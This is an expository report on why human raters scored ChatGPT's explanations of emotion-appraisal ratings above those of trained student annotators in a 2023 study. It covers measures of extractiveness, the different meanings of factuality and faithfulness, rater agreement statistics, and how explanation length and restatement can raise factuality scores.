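# Why human raters can score language-model explanations above human-written ones on factuality and usefulness

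## Rationales, raters and scores: the terms needed

A rationale is a short free-text explanation of why a person or a language model chose a particular label, rating or answer. Raters who don't know who wrote the rationales sometimes score a model's higher than those of trained human writers, even on factuality. In *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023), ChatGPT's rationales averaged 0.84 for factuality on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of two linguistics students trained for the task averaged 0.73. The researchers suggest that the model's "verbosity and extractiveness" may account for the gap. To judge that suggestion, readers need to know what the scores measure, and several of the terms have more than one meaning.

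### What a rationale is, and who writes and scores it

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, gives an example from a task about pairs of sentences. One sentence describes a race dog running on a track, and the other has the dog running around his yard. The correct label is "contradiction", and the rationale is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." The writer supplied that fact, which appears in neither sentence. Free-text rationales suit tasks that involve reasoning because writers can go beyond the given text in this way.

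Researchers collect rationales as extra data to help a model with its main task, as examples from which a model learns to explain its own answers, and as a reference for judging model explanations. The rationales used for training no longer have to come from people. *TLRD* (2026), for example, uses a large "teacher" model's rationales to train a smaller model to reason over tables. Users also read rationales. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes that in fact-checking, people want to know how a model reached its verdict so that they can decide how far to rely on it.

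Human-written explanations vary greatly in quality. Wiegreffe and Marasović mention a dataset of commonsense questions in which the sentence "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" serves as the explanation for 529 different items, probably all written by a single worker. A model's win over the "human baseline", meaning the human-written text it is compared with, therefore depends a good deal on who wrote that text and under what instructions.

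These studies involve two groups of people, and many papers, including the one by Zhan and colleagues, call both groups annotators. Here, annotators are the people who write the human rationales, and raters are the people who score rationales, whoever wrote them. In the emotion study, the annotators were the two students and the raters were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

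### Two meanings of "extractive"

In research on explanations, an "extractive rationale" is usually a set of words highlighted in the input to justify the label, with no text written by the explainer. Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer to call these "highlights". In research on summarisation, a text is extractive to the degree that it reuses the wording of its source. A free-text rationale can be extractive in this second sense, because its writer may compose whole sentences but take most of the phrases from the post. Zhan and colleagues use the second sense when they call ChatGPT's rationales extractive. The ratings this report seeks to explain do not involve highlights.

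The usual measure of extractiveness is the novel-bigram rate, the share of a text's bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) that do not occur in the source. A low rate means high extractiveness. *Making Science Simple* (2022) applies the same calculation to word sequences of other lengths in summaries of scientific articles.

Suppose a forum post reads, "The clinic closed on Friday and nobody told me when it will open again." A rationale for judging that the writer feels little control might be, "The narrator feels powerless because the clinic closed on Friday and nobody told them when it will open." The rationale has 18 words, so it has 17 bigrams. Ten of these appear in the post: the seven from "the clinic" to "nobody told", plus "when it", "it will" and "will open". The other seven are new: "the narrator", "narrator feels", "feels powerless", "powerless because", "because the", "told them" and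 "them when". The novel-bigram rate is 7/17, or about 41%.

For comparison, *Multi-News* (2019) reports rates of about 57% for the reference summaries in two large news collections and 73% for those in an older, smaller one. Such rates are hard to compare across studies. A longer source contains more word pairs, so more of them will appear in the summary by chance, and researchers differ in what they count as the source. Zhan and colleagues included the question that the writer had to answer along with the post, so repeating the question's wording also lowers a rationale's rate.

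*Newsroom* (2018) offers two further measures. Coverage is the share of a text's words that belong to a copied run, and density is the average length of the copied run each word belongs to, with new words counted as zero. The clinic rationale contains copied runs of one, eight and four words, so its coverage is 13/18, or 72%, and its density is (1² + 8² + 4²)/18, or 4.5. Two-fifths of the sentence's bigrams are new, but nearly three-quarters of its words come from the post, eight of them in a single run.

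None of these measures captures meaning. Deleting "nobody" from the post gives "The clinic closed on Friday and told me when it will open again." This sentence is false, but only one of its twelve bigrams (8%) is new.

### Four meanings of "accurate"

A rationale can easily agree with the text it discusses without being true of the world, or the reverse. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text supplied to a model states that Google was founded in 2001. The model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text.

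Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) found the same split in news summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Trained raters checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles for content that the articles did not support. The human-written summary of one article, about a candidate for mayor of London, gave the year of the election, 2016, which does not appear in the article. The year is right, but a strict check against the source would still count it as an error. But over 90% of the material that writers or models had added from outside the articles was wrong.

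Researchers use the names for these two properties inconsistently. Maynez and colleagues use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for truth about the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that other researchers treat the source itself as the fact, which makes the two words mean the same thing. The emotion study does this too, since its factuality question asked whether the rationale "faithfully reflects what's stated in the post". A score of 0.84 therefore measures how well the rationale agrees with the post, not whether the post itself was true.

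Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) defines it as whether a rationale seems believable "regardless of truth". A rater who checks each statement against the post is measuring factuality, while one who reads quickly and finds nothing jarring is measuring something closer to plausibility, and both may give the same rating.

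The remaining sense is faithfulness to the model, meaning whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates this from plausibility and gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong account of the model's reasoning. This may be the worst outcome, since the judge has no reason to doubt the account.

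These ratings do not measure whether a rationale is faithful to the model's computation, because raters see only the post, the score and the rationale. Testing faithfulness requires separate experiments. In one that Sun describes, the experimenter inserts a word into the input, and if the model's answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. Even these tests are proxies, because nobody can directly observe the model's reasoning and compare it with the explanation. Human rationales can be unfaithful too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched.

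Some definitions blur this distinction. Li and colleagues count a rationale as faithful if either the model's actual computation or the evidence provided supports it, so a rationale can easily count as faithful even when the computation doesn't support it.

To measure usefulness, Zhan and colleagues asked raters whether a rationale gives useful or informative insights into the emotional judgement it is meant to explain. The answer is the rater's opinion of how informative the text is. Sun instead uses "utility" to mean whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as making more accurate decisions, and measuring that takes an experiment in which people make decisions. In *TLRD*, five people with a postgraduate background in computer science rated "Decision-Support Utility" from 1 to 5. Despite its name, this scale measured how helpful the rationales looked to the raters. Their average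 rating on one dataset rose from 3.0 for the untuned model to 4.4 after training.

### How answers become scores

Raters usually work in one of two formats. In absolute scoring, the rater reads one rationale and picks from a short ordered set of answers, such as 1 to 5 or yes / minor error / no. Papers generally call this a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) explains that a Likert scale is strictly a group of related questions, and a single question is a Likert item. "Likert-style" covers both. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text used this format.

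The researchers turn answers into a score by assigning each answer a number and taking the average. In the emotion study, "yes" counted as 1, "no" as 0, and "minor error" (for factuality) or "maybe" (for usefulness) as 0.5. Relevance had five steps, which counted as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The researchers chose to count a minor error as exactly half a point, and some people criticize averaging ordered answers in this way.

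In a head-to-head comparison, the rater sees two rationales for the same item and chooses the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The result is a win percentage or, when there are many models and many pairs, a ranking score like the Elo ratings of chess players. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that people find choosing easier than giving absolute scores, because scoring requires them to keep the same standard from the first text to the last.

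The drawback is that a win is only relative, so a poor rationale can win against a worse one. The choice also doesn't show whether grammar, length or correctness decided it. For that reason, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) used both formats in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*. They paired explanations written by crowdworkers with explanations written by GPT-3 and collected three choices for each pair. In a separate study, raters scored single explanations on seven qualities, including factuality and grammar.

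### Agreement between raters

If two raters give the same rationale very different scores, the average means little. Counting how often they agree is a poor check, because some agreement is chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which 95% of items belong to one of two categories. Two people who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of items on average.

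Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this. It compares the disagreement between raters on the same item with the disagreement one would expect if the same scores had landed on items at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The measure is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. For ordered answers, it can weight large differences more heavily than small ones. Zhan and colleagues used the version that squares the numerical difference between answers.

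A low alpha may reflect uniformly good texts as well as careless raters, because alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the variation among all the scores, and scores hardly vary when nearly every text gets top marks. For example, two raters might judge four rationales as yes/yes, yes/minor error, no/no and yes/yes. If yes counts as 1, minor error as 0.5 and no as 0, the squared differences between the two raters' scores for the same rationale average 0.0625. The squared differences between all pairs of the eight scores average 0.42, so alpha is 1 − 0.0625/0.42, or 0.85. If both raters had said yes to the third rationale as well, they would still disagree only about the second, by the same half point. But the average across all pairs would also be 0.0625, and alpha would fall to 0.

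Researchers have not settled on how high alpha should be. A common rule, from Krippendorff, is to rely on data with an alpha above 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. In the emotion study, alpha was 0.590 for factuality and 0.668 for usefulness, which Zhan and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a similar alpha of 0.571 for single grades on a scale from 0 to 4, but describes it as below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable. The same study found that averages over a panel of raters were much more reliable than single grades, scoring 0.802 on a related measure. An average over enough raters can therefore still be informative when alpha is middling.

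A high alpha does not show that a scale measures what it is named for. Artstein and Poesio write that good agreement "cannot ensure validity", since two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. In a classroom example from *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), observers who record student engagement by counting raised hands will agree very well but miss every pupil who is quietly paying attention.

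Shared error is a more serious worry than random disagreement when comparing model and human rationales. Random disagreement makes both averages less certain without favouring either side, but shared error can favour one side. For example, all the raters might give a text a higher factuality score because it makes a good general impression (the halo effect). Shared error of this kind also tends to raise alpha.

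## The 2023 study of emotion appraisals

Zhan and colleagues wanted to find out whether language models can work out from a text how its writer sees their situation. Psychologists call such a judgement an appraisal, and appraisal theories hold that it shapes which emotion a person feels. Someone who loses a job may feel regret if they blame their own mistakes, anger if they think the employer treated them unfairly on purpose, and relief if the workplace was toxic anyway. The comparison of model and human rationales was one part of this project, and the researchers call its result surprising.

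The study appeared in December 2023, and the model it calls ChatGPT was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The study is still a useful example of how people judge rationales, because the paper includes the wording of the questions, the average scores and one fully worked example.

### The posts and the annotators

The posts come from a Reddit forum where people sought support during the Covid-19 pandemic. Zhan, Sosea and colleagues (2022) had collected about 1,900 of them for *Why Do You Feel This Way?*, a study of what triggers particular emotions. The 2023 study used 241 of these, averaging 176 tokens each (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark).

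For each post, an annotator answered 24 questions taken from a review of the appraisals that psychologists have studied. Each question asked to what extent the narrator thought something was true, for example that other people were to blame or that the narrator could cope with the consequences. The annotator chose a number from 1 to 9, or "not mentioned", and then explained the choice. The researchers later dropped the questions about fairness, social norms and personal values because about 80% of the answers to them were "not mentioned", which left 21 questions.

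The two linguistics students, both native English speakers, trained on posts that the research group had already annotated, and the researchers gave them feedback throughout. Each post took about half an hour, or 75 seconds per question for reading, rating and explaining. Both students annotated 40 of the posts, and only one annotated each of the others, for a total of more than 6,700 answers. Their rationales averaged 28.9 tokens and were usually a single sentence, although the sample rationale in their instructions was 71 words long. The workload probably contributed to this brevity, in which case the "human baseline" reflects how two people write when they have thousands of explanations to produce.

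The group has described these annotators both as experts and as laypeople, and the choice greatly changes how the result comes across. The paper's appendix calls them "our human experts". The abstract of *Towards Emotionally-Intelligent AI Systems* (Zhan, 2026), the first author's doctoral dissertation, summarizes the same line of work by saying that models match or beat "laypeople". Both labels are defensible, since the students had training in linguistics and in this task but, as far as the paper reports, not in psychology.

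The students' ratings also served as the correct answers for the rest of the study. On the 40 shared posts, the two students' ratings differed by 1.7 points on average when both gave a number, and the rank correlation between them was 0.50. (A rank correlation is 1 when two people put all the items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.) Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts how they had seen their own situations, so for most posts the "correct" rating is one student's interpretation.

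### From 241 posts to 65 items

The researchers gave the same questions to six models: ChatGPT, FLAN-T5, two sizes of Alpaca and two sizes of Dolly. ChatGPT gave its rating and rationale in one reply. The others couldn't do this, so the researchers prompted them for the rating first and then the rationale.

The raters saw only a small part of this output: 65 rationales each from ChatGPT, FLAN-T5 and the smaller Alpaca, and 108 from the students. The researchers reasoned that a rationale explains a particular rating, so they kept only the items (a post paired with one of the 21 questions) where all three models had come within one point of an annotator's rating. The full dataset contains about 5,000 items, although the answer to many is "not mentioned".

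This filter is reasonable for studying rationales separately from ratings, but it favours the models. Across the whole dataset, ChatGPT's ratings differed from the annotators' by 1.7 points on average, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The filter excluded the rationales ChatGPT wrote for ratings that were far off. ChatGPT's factuality score of 0.84 therefore measures how well it explained roughly correct ratings, on items that two weaker models also rated roughly correctly.

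The students' rationales did not go through an equivalent filter. If both students had written a rationale for an item, the raters saw both, even though the models only had to agree with one of the students. The totals of 108 and 65 imply that 43 of the 65 items had two student rationales. When the students read a post differently, one of their rationales could defend a rating that neither the other student nor any model gave. The paper does not report how often this happened or how those rationales scored.

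The crowdworkers completed a qualification and training stage before rating. Two of them scored each rationale, in random order and without knowing who had written it. The researchers told them in the instructions that the rating each rationale explained was "verified to be correct", though it was either a student's own rating or a model's rating within one point of a student's. The researchers presumably wanted raters to judge the explanation and not the rating, but the instruction causes trouble when a rater disagrees with the rating, as the example below shows.

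Raters then answered four questions. For factuality, "yes" meant that the rationale was accurate, "minor error" meant that it had "some minor errors or omissions", and "no" meant that it had significant errors, misrepresentations or invented content. So a rationale that stated nothing false could lose half a point for leaving something out. For usefulness, "yes" required clear and informative explanations, and "maybe" meant that the rationale was unclear or did not fully address the reasons for the rating.

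For relevance, raters judged whether the rationale kept to the question, with instructions to watch for irrelevant material. For justification, they answered yes or no to whether the rationale adequately explained why the rating was right.

### The scores

The averages for the 65 items, with every answer converted to a number from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Writer | Tokens | Novel bigrams | Factuality | Relevance | Justification | Usefulness |
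|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 28.9 | 86.7% | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | 58.0 | 81.8% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Alpaca-7B | 48.6 | 71.9% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| FLAN-T5 | 45.3 | 16.0% | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

ChatGPT led the annotators by 0.11 on factuality and by 0.13 on usefulness. It tied on relevance and was slightly behind on justification.

Factuality scores move in half-point steps, so a gap of 0.11 equals 22% of judgements (about one in five) moving up one step. ChatGPT's 65 rationales received 130 judgements, and the two averages would have been equal if 29 of these had been "minor error" instead of "yes". The usefulness gap equals about one judgement in four moving up one step.

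Zhan and colleagues report no significance test for these ratings, although they do report some for other results. The published averages still allow a rough check. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of m cannot have a standard deviation above √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.44 for the annotators' factuality scores and 0.37 for ChatGPT's. The standard error of the gap is then at most

√(0.44²/108 + 0.37²/65) ≈ 0.06

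In that worst case, the 95% interval is about −0.01 to 0.23 for the factuality gap and about 0.01 to 0.25 for the usefulness gap. Many answers fell in the middle of the scale, so the real scores were probably less spread out, and the factuality gap would probably be statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

This calculation treats each rationale as independent evidence, but two students wrote all 108 human rationales. If one of them had a habit that raters disliked, such as writing very short answers, it would appear in dozens of rationales. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about how ChatGPT compares with these two students than about how it compares with people in general.

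The appendix reports another round of ratings, for items on which all six models had come within a point of an annotator. It covers 30 human rationales and 26 from each model. The annotators' rationales averaged 0.68 for factuality and ChatGPT's averaged 0.88, a difference equivalent to raising two in five ratings by one step. ChatGPT also scored higher on usefulness (0.88 to 0.77). Relevance was again level, at 4.42 for ChatGPT and 4.43 for the annotators on the original five-point scale, and the annotators again scored higher on justification (0.92 to 0.85).

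The pattern held across all four questions, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than a replication. Any item that passes the six-model filter would also pass the three-model filter, so the two rounds may share many items, and the same two students wrote the human rationales in both.

The paper also does not report how well raters agreed about the students' and ChatGPT's rationales alone, which is the agreement that matters here. The alpha of 0.590 for factuality is less informative because it covers all the rationales in the 65-item round, including FLAN-T5's very poor ones. Raters can easily agree that such texts are bad, and the wider spread of scores raises alpha. When the 26-item round added three more weak models, alpha for factuality rose to 0.721.

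### The post about masks

To explain ChatGPT's lead, the researchers present one item in detail. The narrator is a student entering their final year of school. They support masks, but wearing one triggers their migraines and makes a sensory disability harder to live with. They write that "it looks like we have to wear them for the next school year" and ask where to get masks that would suit them better.

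The question was how much the narrator thought other people were controlling what was happening. The annotator and ChatGPT both answered 1 out of 9, meaning not at all.

The annotator's rationale was "The narrator does not mention anyone else as controlling what's happening in the situation." One rater marked its factuality as "minor error" and the other as "no", for an average of 0.25. Both chose "maybe" for usefulness, for an average of 0.50.

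ChatGPT wrote, "The text does not suggest that other people are controlling the situation," and added that the narrator "is simply seeking advice on where to find masks" better suited to their needs. The explanation received a "yes" and a "minor error" for factuality and a "yes" and a "maybe" for usefulness, averaging 0.75 on both.

According to Zhan and colleagues, the annotator lost points because the post does hint slightly that others are in control, since the school is deciding on the mask policy. They think ChatGPT scored higher because it also summarised information from the post.

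The hint counts against both rationales, however, and if anything more against ChatGPT's. The post never names anyone as being in control, so the annotator's claim that the narrator "does not mention" such a person is literally true. ChatGPT claimed that the text does not *suggest* such a person, but on the researchers' own reading it does. ChatGPT's added sentence is true, or nearly so ("simply" leaves out most of the post, which is about how bad masks are for the narrator), but it doesn't repair the error because it has nothing to do with who decides the mask policy. ChatGPT's rationale still scored three times as high as the annotator's on factuality.

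The instruction about verified ratings makes this item even harder to interpret. A rating of 1 means the narrator did not think other people were in control at all. The raters had been told to treat that rating as correct, and a rationale that defends it has to deny that anyone else was in control. A rater who noticed the hint about the school could either trust the rating and pass the rationale, or trust the post and fail it. The two answers for the annotator's text and the two for ChatGPT's may simply reflect different ways of handling this conflict.

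Different pairs of raters may also have scored the annotator's text and ChatGPT's, because the researchers distributed rationales to raters at random. With two raters per text, the gap of 0.50 amounts to two one-step differences, so one strict rater could account for much of it. The researchers chose this item to illustrate their explanation, so it doesn't show how common such cases were among the 65.

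The example shows that a rater can give a rationale a high factuality score even when its answer to the question contains the same mistake as a low-scoring one. It also illustrates wordiness fairly well, since ChatGPT's rationale has 30 words and the annotator's has 14. It is a poor example of copying, because the annotator borrowed a larger share of the wording, mostly by repeating the question. Counting word pairs within sentences, 9 of the annotator's 13 pairs (69%) do not appear in the post or the question, compared with 22 of ChatGPT's 28 (79%). ChatGPT restated the narrator's request mainly in its own words.

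### Wordiness and copying in the study's own data

The researchers think that wordiness and copying helped ChatGPT especially where the rating was low. This view has some merit. A low rating often means that the post contains little or nothing on the subject, so the writer has to explain the rating by what is missing. One sentence is enough, but it gives a rater almost nothing to check against the post. If the writer also summarises the post, the rater will at least recognise some of the summary, whether or not it is relevant to the question.

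They ran no experiment to test the idea, though, such as shortening ChatGPT's rationales, padding the students' or comparing long and short texts by the same writer. The evidence is that ChatGPT's texts were longer and a little more extractive on average, and that they also scored higher. ChatGPT's texts surely differed from the students' in other ways, such as tone, grammar and how much of the post they took into account, and any of these could have affected the ratings.

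The figures for length and copying must be averages over a much larger set of rationales than the ones people rated. The paper lists the same 28.9 and 58.0 tokens, and the same 86.7% and 81.8% novel bigrams, for both the 65-item round and the 26-item round, and the annotators' figures match those it gives for the whole dataset. Among the 65 items, ChatGPT's texts could therefore have been three times as long as the students' or hardly longer.

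An unfinished draft of *Evaluating Subjective Appraisals of Emotions in Large Language Models* compares rationales by an annotator and by ChatGPT for a post about long Covid. On four of the first nine questions, both gave a rating of 1 or 2, and ChatGPT's rationales were shorter (14 words to the annotator's 26, 14 to 37, 20 to 26, and 39 to 44). On the other five, at least one of the two ratings was 3 or higher, and ChatGPT's rationales were longer. This is only one post from a draft, and the mask example shows the opposite pattern, but the result is unexpected if ChatGPT's wordiness helped it most on low ratings.

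The evidence on copying is even weaker. ChatGPT's novel-bigram rate was 4.9 points below the annotators'. The rate understates how much familiar wording a rater would have seen, because ChatGPT wrote more. ChatGPT reused 18.2% of its bigrams, or about 10 of the 57 in a 58-token text, compared with about 4 in an annotator's 29-token text. But most of that difference comes from length. At the annotators' rate of reuse, a text as long as ChatGPT's would still have contained 7 or 8 reused bigrams.

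The researchers' measure of reused wording counts phrases repeated from the prompt as well as from the post. The draft prints a prompt that tells ChatGPT to answer "NA" "if the text doesn't address this question". Two of ChatGPT's rationales for the long Covid post begin "The text does not address the question", and neither shares a single word pair with the post. Repeating the prompt cannot make a rationale more faithful to the post. If raters reward copying because they recognise the narrator's words, the measure includes irrelevant copying along with the relevant kind.

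The other models' explanations also differed in length and in how much they copied, so they provide a further check. The table lists every writer in the 26-item round by explanation length, from longest to shortest.

| Writer | Tokens | Novel bigrams | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly-7B | 79.7 | 51.3% | 0.32 |
| Dolly-12B | 73.3 | 55.1% | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT | 58.0 | 81.8% | 0.88 |
| Alpaca-7B | 48.6 | 71.9% | 0.57 |
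| FLAN-T5 | 45.3 | 16.0% | 0.44 |
| Annotators | 28.9 | 86.7% | 0.68 |
| Alpaca-13B | 19.7 | 10.9% | 0.03 |

The two Dolly models wrote the longest rationales but scored well below the students. The students and ChatGPT copied the least and scored the highest.

Most of these comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear, because several of the models barely did the task. More than 84% of the larger Alpaca's rationales consisted of the words "Tell us why", taken from the prompt. One Dolly rationale described a plan to go outside and play with a remote-controlled helicopter. FLAN-T5's low factuality score is hard to interpret. Excluding sources with very short outputs, it copied by far the most from the post, which might be expected to make its rationales faithful. But it sometimes repeated its rating instead of giving a reason, and raters gave it only 0.29 for relevance in the 65-item round.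 The low factuality score could reflect their dislike of copied text, or their refusal to credit something that was not an explanation.

The smaller Alpaca is the best test of whether length and extractiveness are enough to earn a higher factuality score than the students. Its rationales were about 70% longer than theirs and clearly more extractive. They were also on topic, with a relevance score of 0.82 in the 65-item round. Yet they scored 0.55 on factuality, against the students' 0.73. Raters evidently noticed something wrong with the content despite the extra length. Length could still help an otherwise sound rationale, and the researchers' explanation requires only this weaker claim.

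ChatGPT led only on factuality and usefulness, the two questions whose wording rewards additional content. The factuality rubric penalises omissions, and the usefulness question is about how informative a text is, while the relevance question penalises material that strays from the point. This points to a more specific explanation than long rationales simply making a good impression. If that were the reason, one would expect ChatGPT to score higher on relevance and justification as well. The students' scores of 0.88 and 0.95 on those questions left little room for a lead, but in the 26-item round ChatGPT was 0.07 behind on justification.

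The length of ChatGPT's rationales may therefore have mattered because of what the questions asked, not because raters were careless. A rater who follows the instructions should mark down a rationale that leaves out something important. ChatGPT's rationales may also have actually been better on these two counts, a possibility the researchers do not discuss. A student who spends 75 seconds on a question will sometimes miss a relevant detail, and if ChatGPT mentioned it, the higher score was deserved. The published averages do not distinguish these deserved points from points for irrelevant additions like the one in the mask example.

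### Later work by the same group

In a later study from the same group, *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (2024), Zhan, Zheng and colleagues had models write messages that offer a distressed person another way to see their situation. Practising psychologists rated the messages, and even small models scored higher than human writers when they followed guidance written by psychologists. Professional raters can therefore also score models above people, but these messages were a form of support, not explanations of a rating, and the study did not test why ChatGPT's rationales had done well in 2023.

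Zhan's 2025 dissertation prospectus includes preliminary results for newer models on identifying appraisals. The rank correlations ranged from 0.395 for o1-mini to 0.464 for GPT-4o when it reasoned step by step, compared with 0.388 for GPT-3.5 in the 2023 paper. These figures cover the models' appraisal ratings, not human scores of their rationales.

In the 2026 dissertation, Zhan reports that in supportive conversations, models reuse the same "discourse moves" from one turn to the next at nearly double the rate of humans. A discourse move is what a reply does for the person, such as giving advice or acknowledging a feeling. Standard measures of text similarity don't detect this repetition. In the mask example, ChatGPT followed a denial with a summary of the post. If a model did this after every denial, a novel-bigram rate presumably wouldn't detect the repetition either, because the words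 would be different each time.

The dissertation's abstract repeats the 2023 result and mentions no new analysis of the rationale ratings. Zhan and colleagues released the human ratings along with the rationales, so a new analysis would not be hard to do. A researcher could measure the length of the rationales that people rated and check whether longer ones scored higher among the students' texts alone and among ChatGPT's alone. The researcher could also drop the items where the students disagreed and see how much of the gap remains.

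## How a rating scale can turn length and copying into factuality

A longer text that stays close to its source could score higher on factuality for several reasons, most of which don't require careless raters. It may leave less out, surround a mistake with true statements, make claims that are less likely to be wrong, or simply look more thorough. Researchers can test these possibilities separately by changing the texts or the questions, because each would lead to different results.

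### When an omission counts as an error

The emotion study's rubric counted omissions as minor errors, so its factuality score partly measured how much of the relevant material a rationale included. A rationale with twice as many words has more room to include that material.

*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) measured faithfulness and completeness separately for nine summarisation models. Crowdworkers checked each summary sentence for factual errors, and faithfulness was the share of sentences without one. They also matched the sentences to a list of key facts from the source, and completeness was the share of those facts that a reader could infer from the summary. Claude 2.1 had the highest faithfulness, at 97.4%, but its summaries conveyed only 50.4% of the key facts. GPT-4-turbo scored 96.8% on faithfulness and 66.3% on completeness. A single scale that weighted the two qualities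 equally would move Claude 2.1 from first place on faithfulness to fifth overall.

A factuality scale can reasonably penalise omissions. If a post reads "I tell everyone I'm coping, but I cry every night", a rationale that mentions only the first half is misleading even though it contains no false statement. But a reader who sees a factuality score of 0.73 will probably assume that the writer got things wrong rather than left things out.

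The rubric also limits how much an omission can lower a score, because raters can mark it as a "minor error" but not as a "no". So if omissions explain ChatGPT's lead, the students should have received more "minor error" answers than ChatGPT but about as many "no" answers. Anyone could check this in the ratings that Zhan and colleagues released. A more direct test would ask raters separately whether anything in the rationale is false and whether anything important is missing. If omissions explain the lead, the students should do worse only on the second question. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence to their rationales should not raise their scores, because it doesn't supply what was missing.

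### One false claim among several

Raters gave each rationale a single factuality answer, however many claims it contained, so they had to decide for themselves how much one false claim should count in a longer text.

Suppose a rationale consists of one false claim and is scored by the share of its claims that are correct. It gets 0 out of 1. Adding a true restatement of something in the post raises the score to 1 out of 2, and adding another raises it to 2 out of 3, although the false claim is still there and the reader has learned nothing new about the question. Under a strict rule that fails any text with an error, all three versions score 0. ChatGPT's rationale about masks makes a doubtful denial and then summarizes what the narrator wanted, so it is the kind of text that scores higher when claims are averaged.

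A rater who finds one sentence wrong and the next one right may well see "minor error" as the natural middle answer, whereas the natural answer is "no" when the only sentence is wrong. Raters don't have to count claims for this to happen.

If raters average over claims, accurate padding can raise the score only of a text that contains an error, because a text whose claims are all true already scores 1. Researchers could test for averaging by adding the same sort of accurate, irrelevant sentence to rationales whose main claim is right and to rationales whose main claim is wrong. Only the wrong ones should gain if raters average over claims, but both groups should gain if raters like longer texts in general, at least where the scores leave room.

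Length does nothing by itself here. If a text has *n* claims that are each right with probability *p*, and the writer adds *m* claims that are each right with probability *q*, the expected share of correct claims is

(*np* + *mq*) ÷ (*n* + *m*)

This is higher than *p* only if *q* is higher than *p*. The additions have to be safer than what was there before.

### Why length should often hurt

Under the strict rule, adding a claim lowers a text's chance of passing unless the claim is certain to be right. If each claim is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, a text of *n* claims is free of error with probability *p* to the power *n*. When *p* is 0.9, this probability is 0.9 for one claim, 0.81 for two and 0.73 for three.

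A longer text by a different writer can still win, but each of its claims has to be considerably more likely to be right. To match a single claim that is right 90% of the time, a three-claim text needs about 96.5% accuracy on each claim. In the emotion study, the factuality scores aren't quite the chance that a text contains no error, because of the half points. But if we read them that way, and assume that ChatGPT's rationales made two claims for every one of the students', ChatGPT's claims would have to be right about 92% of the time, against 73% for the students'. That is possible, but it is a much bigger difference than the one between the scores of 0.84 and 0.73.

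This arithmetic probably exaggerates the penalty, because errors tend to occur together. A writer who misunderstands who is speaking in a post, for example, may get every claim wrong. If the claims in an explanation were always all right or all wrong, an explanation with three claims would be no more likely to contain an error than one with a single claim.

Some evidence suggests that the claims a model adds in a longer response are usually more likely to be wrong. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality (2025)*, a model wrote biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of claims were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. If the first half of a 200-word biography is as accurate as a 100-word one, and claims are evenly spread, the second half is only about 90% accurate. For descriptions of other facts, the share of correct claims fell from 98.1% at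 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

However, writing a biography differs from explaining a rating of a post. A biographer soon runs out of well-known facts, while the writer of a rationale can keep restating the post. The biography results are therefore good evidence against the claim that longer texts are generally more accurate, but weak evidence against the claim that restating the post makes a rationale less likely to contain errors.

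*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) asked crowdworkers whether each model response contained a factual error, so a single error was enough for a "yes". Crowdworkers marked errors more often in the shortest and longest responses than in those of medium length. Longer responses have more chances to contain an error, which explains the higher rate for the longest responses but not for the shortest. Raters may distrust very short answers, or the prompts and models that produced short answers may also have produced more errors. The comparison doesn't control for either possibility, so it can't show which is right.

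### Why restating is safer than interpreting

A rationale can both report what the post says and interpret it. For the post about the closed clinic, "Nobody told the narrator when it will open again" is a report, and "The narrator thinks the clinic doesn't care about its patients" is an interpretation. A rater can confirm the report in seconds. The interpretation might be right, and it would tell a reader more about the narrator's feelings, but the post doesn't confirm it or rule it out. When raters are asked whether a rationale agrees with the post, they will usually score the report higher.

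Restatement therefore supplies the safe claims that a longer text needs. Suppose, for illustration, that interpretations are right 73% of the time, a figure borrowed from the students' score, and restatements 99% of the time. In a rationale with one of each, an average of 86% of the claims would be correct, compared with 73% for the interpretation alone. Under the strict rule, the rationale would pass 72% of the time, slightly less often than the interpretation alone. So one restated sentence per rationale could produce a gap as large as ChatGPT's lead, but only if raters give credit for the sentences that are right.

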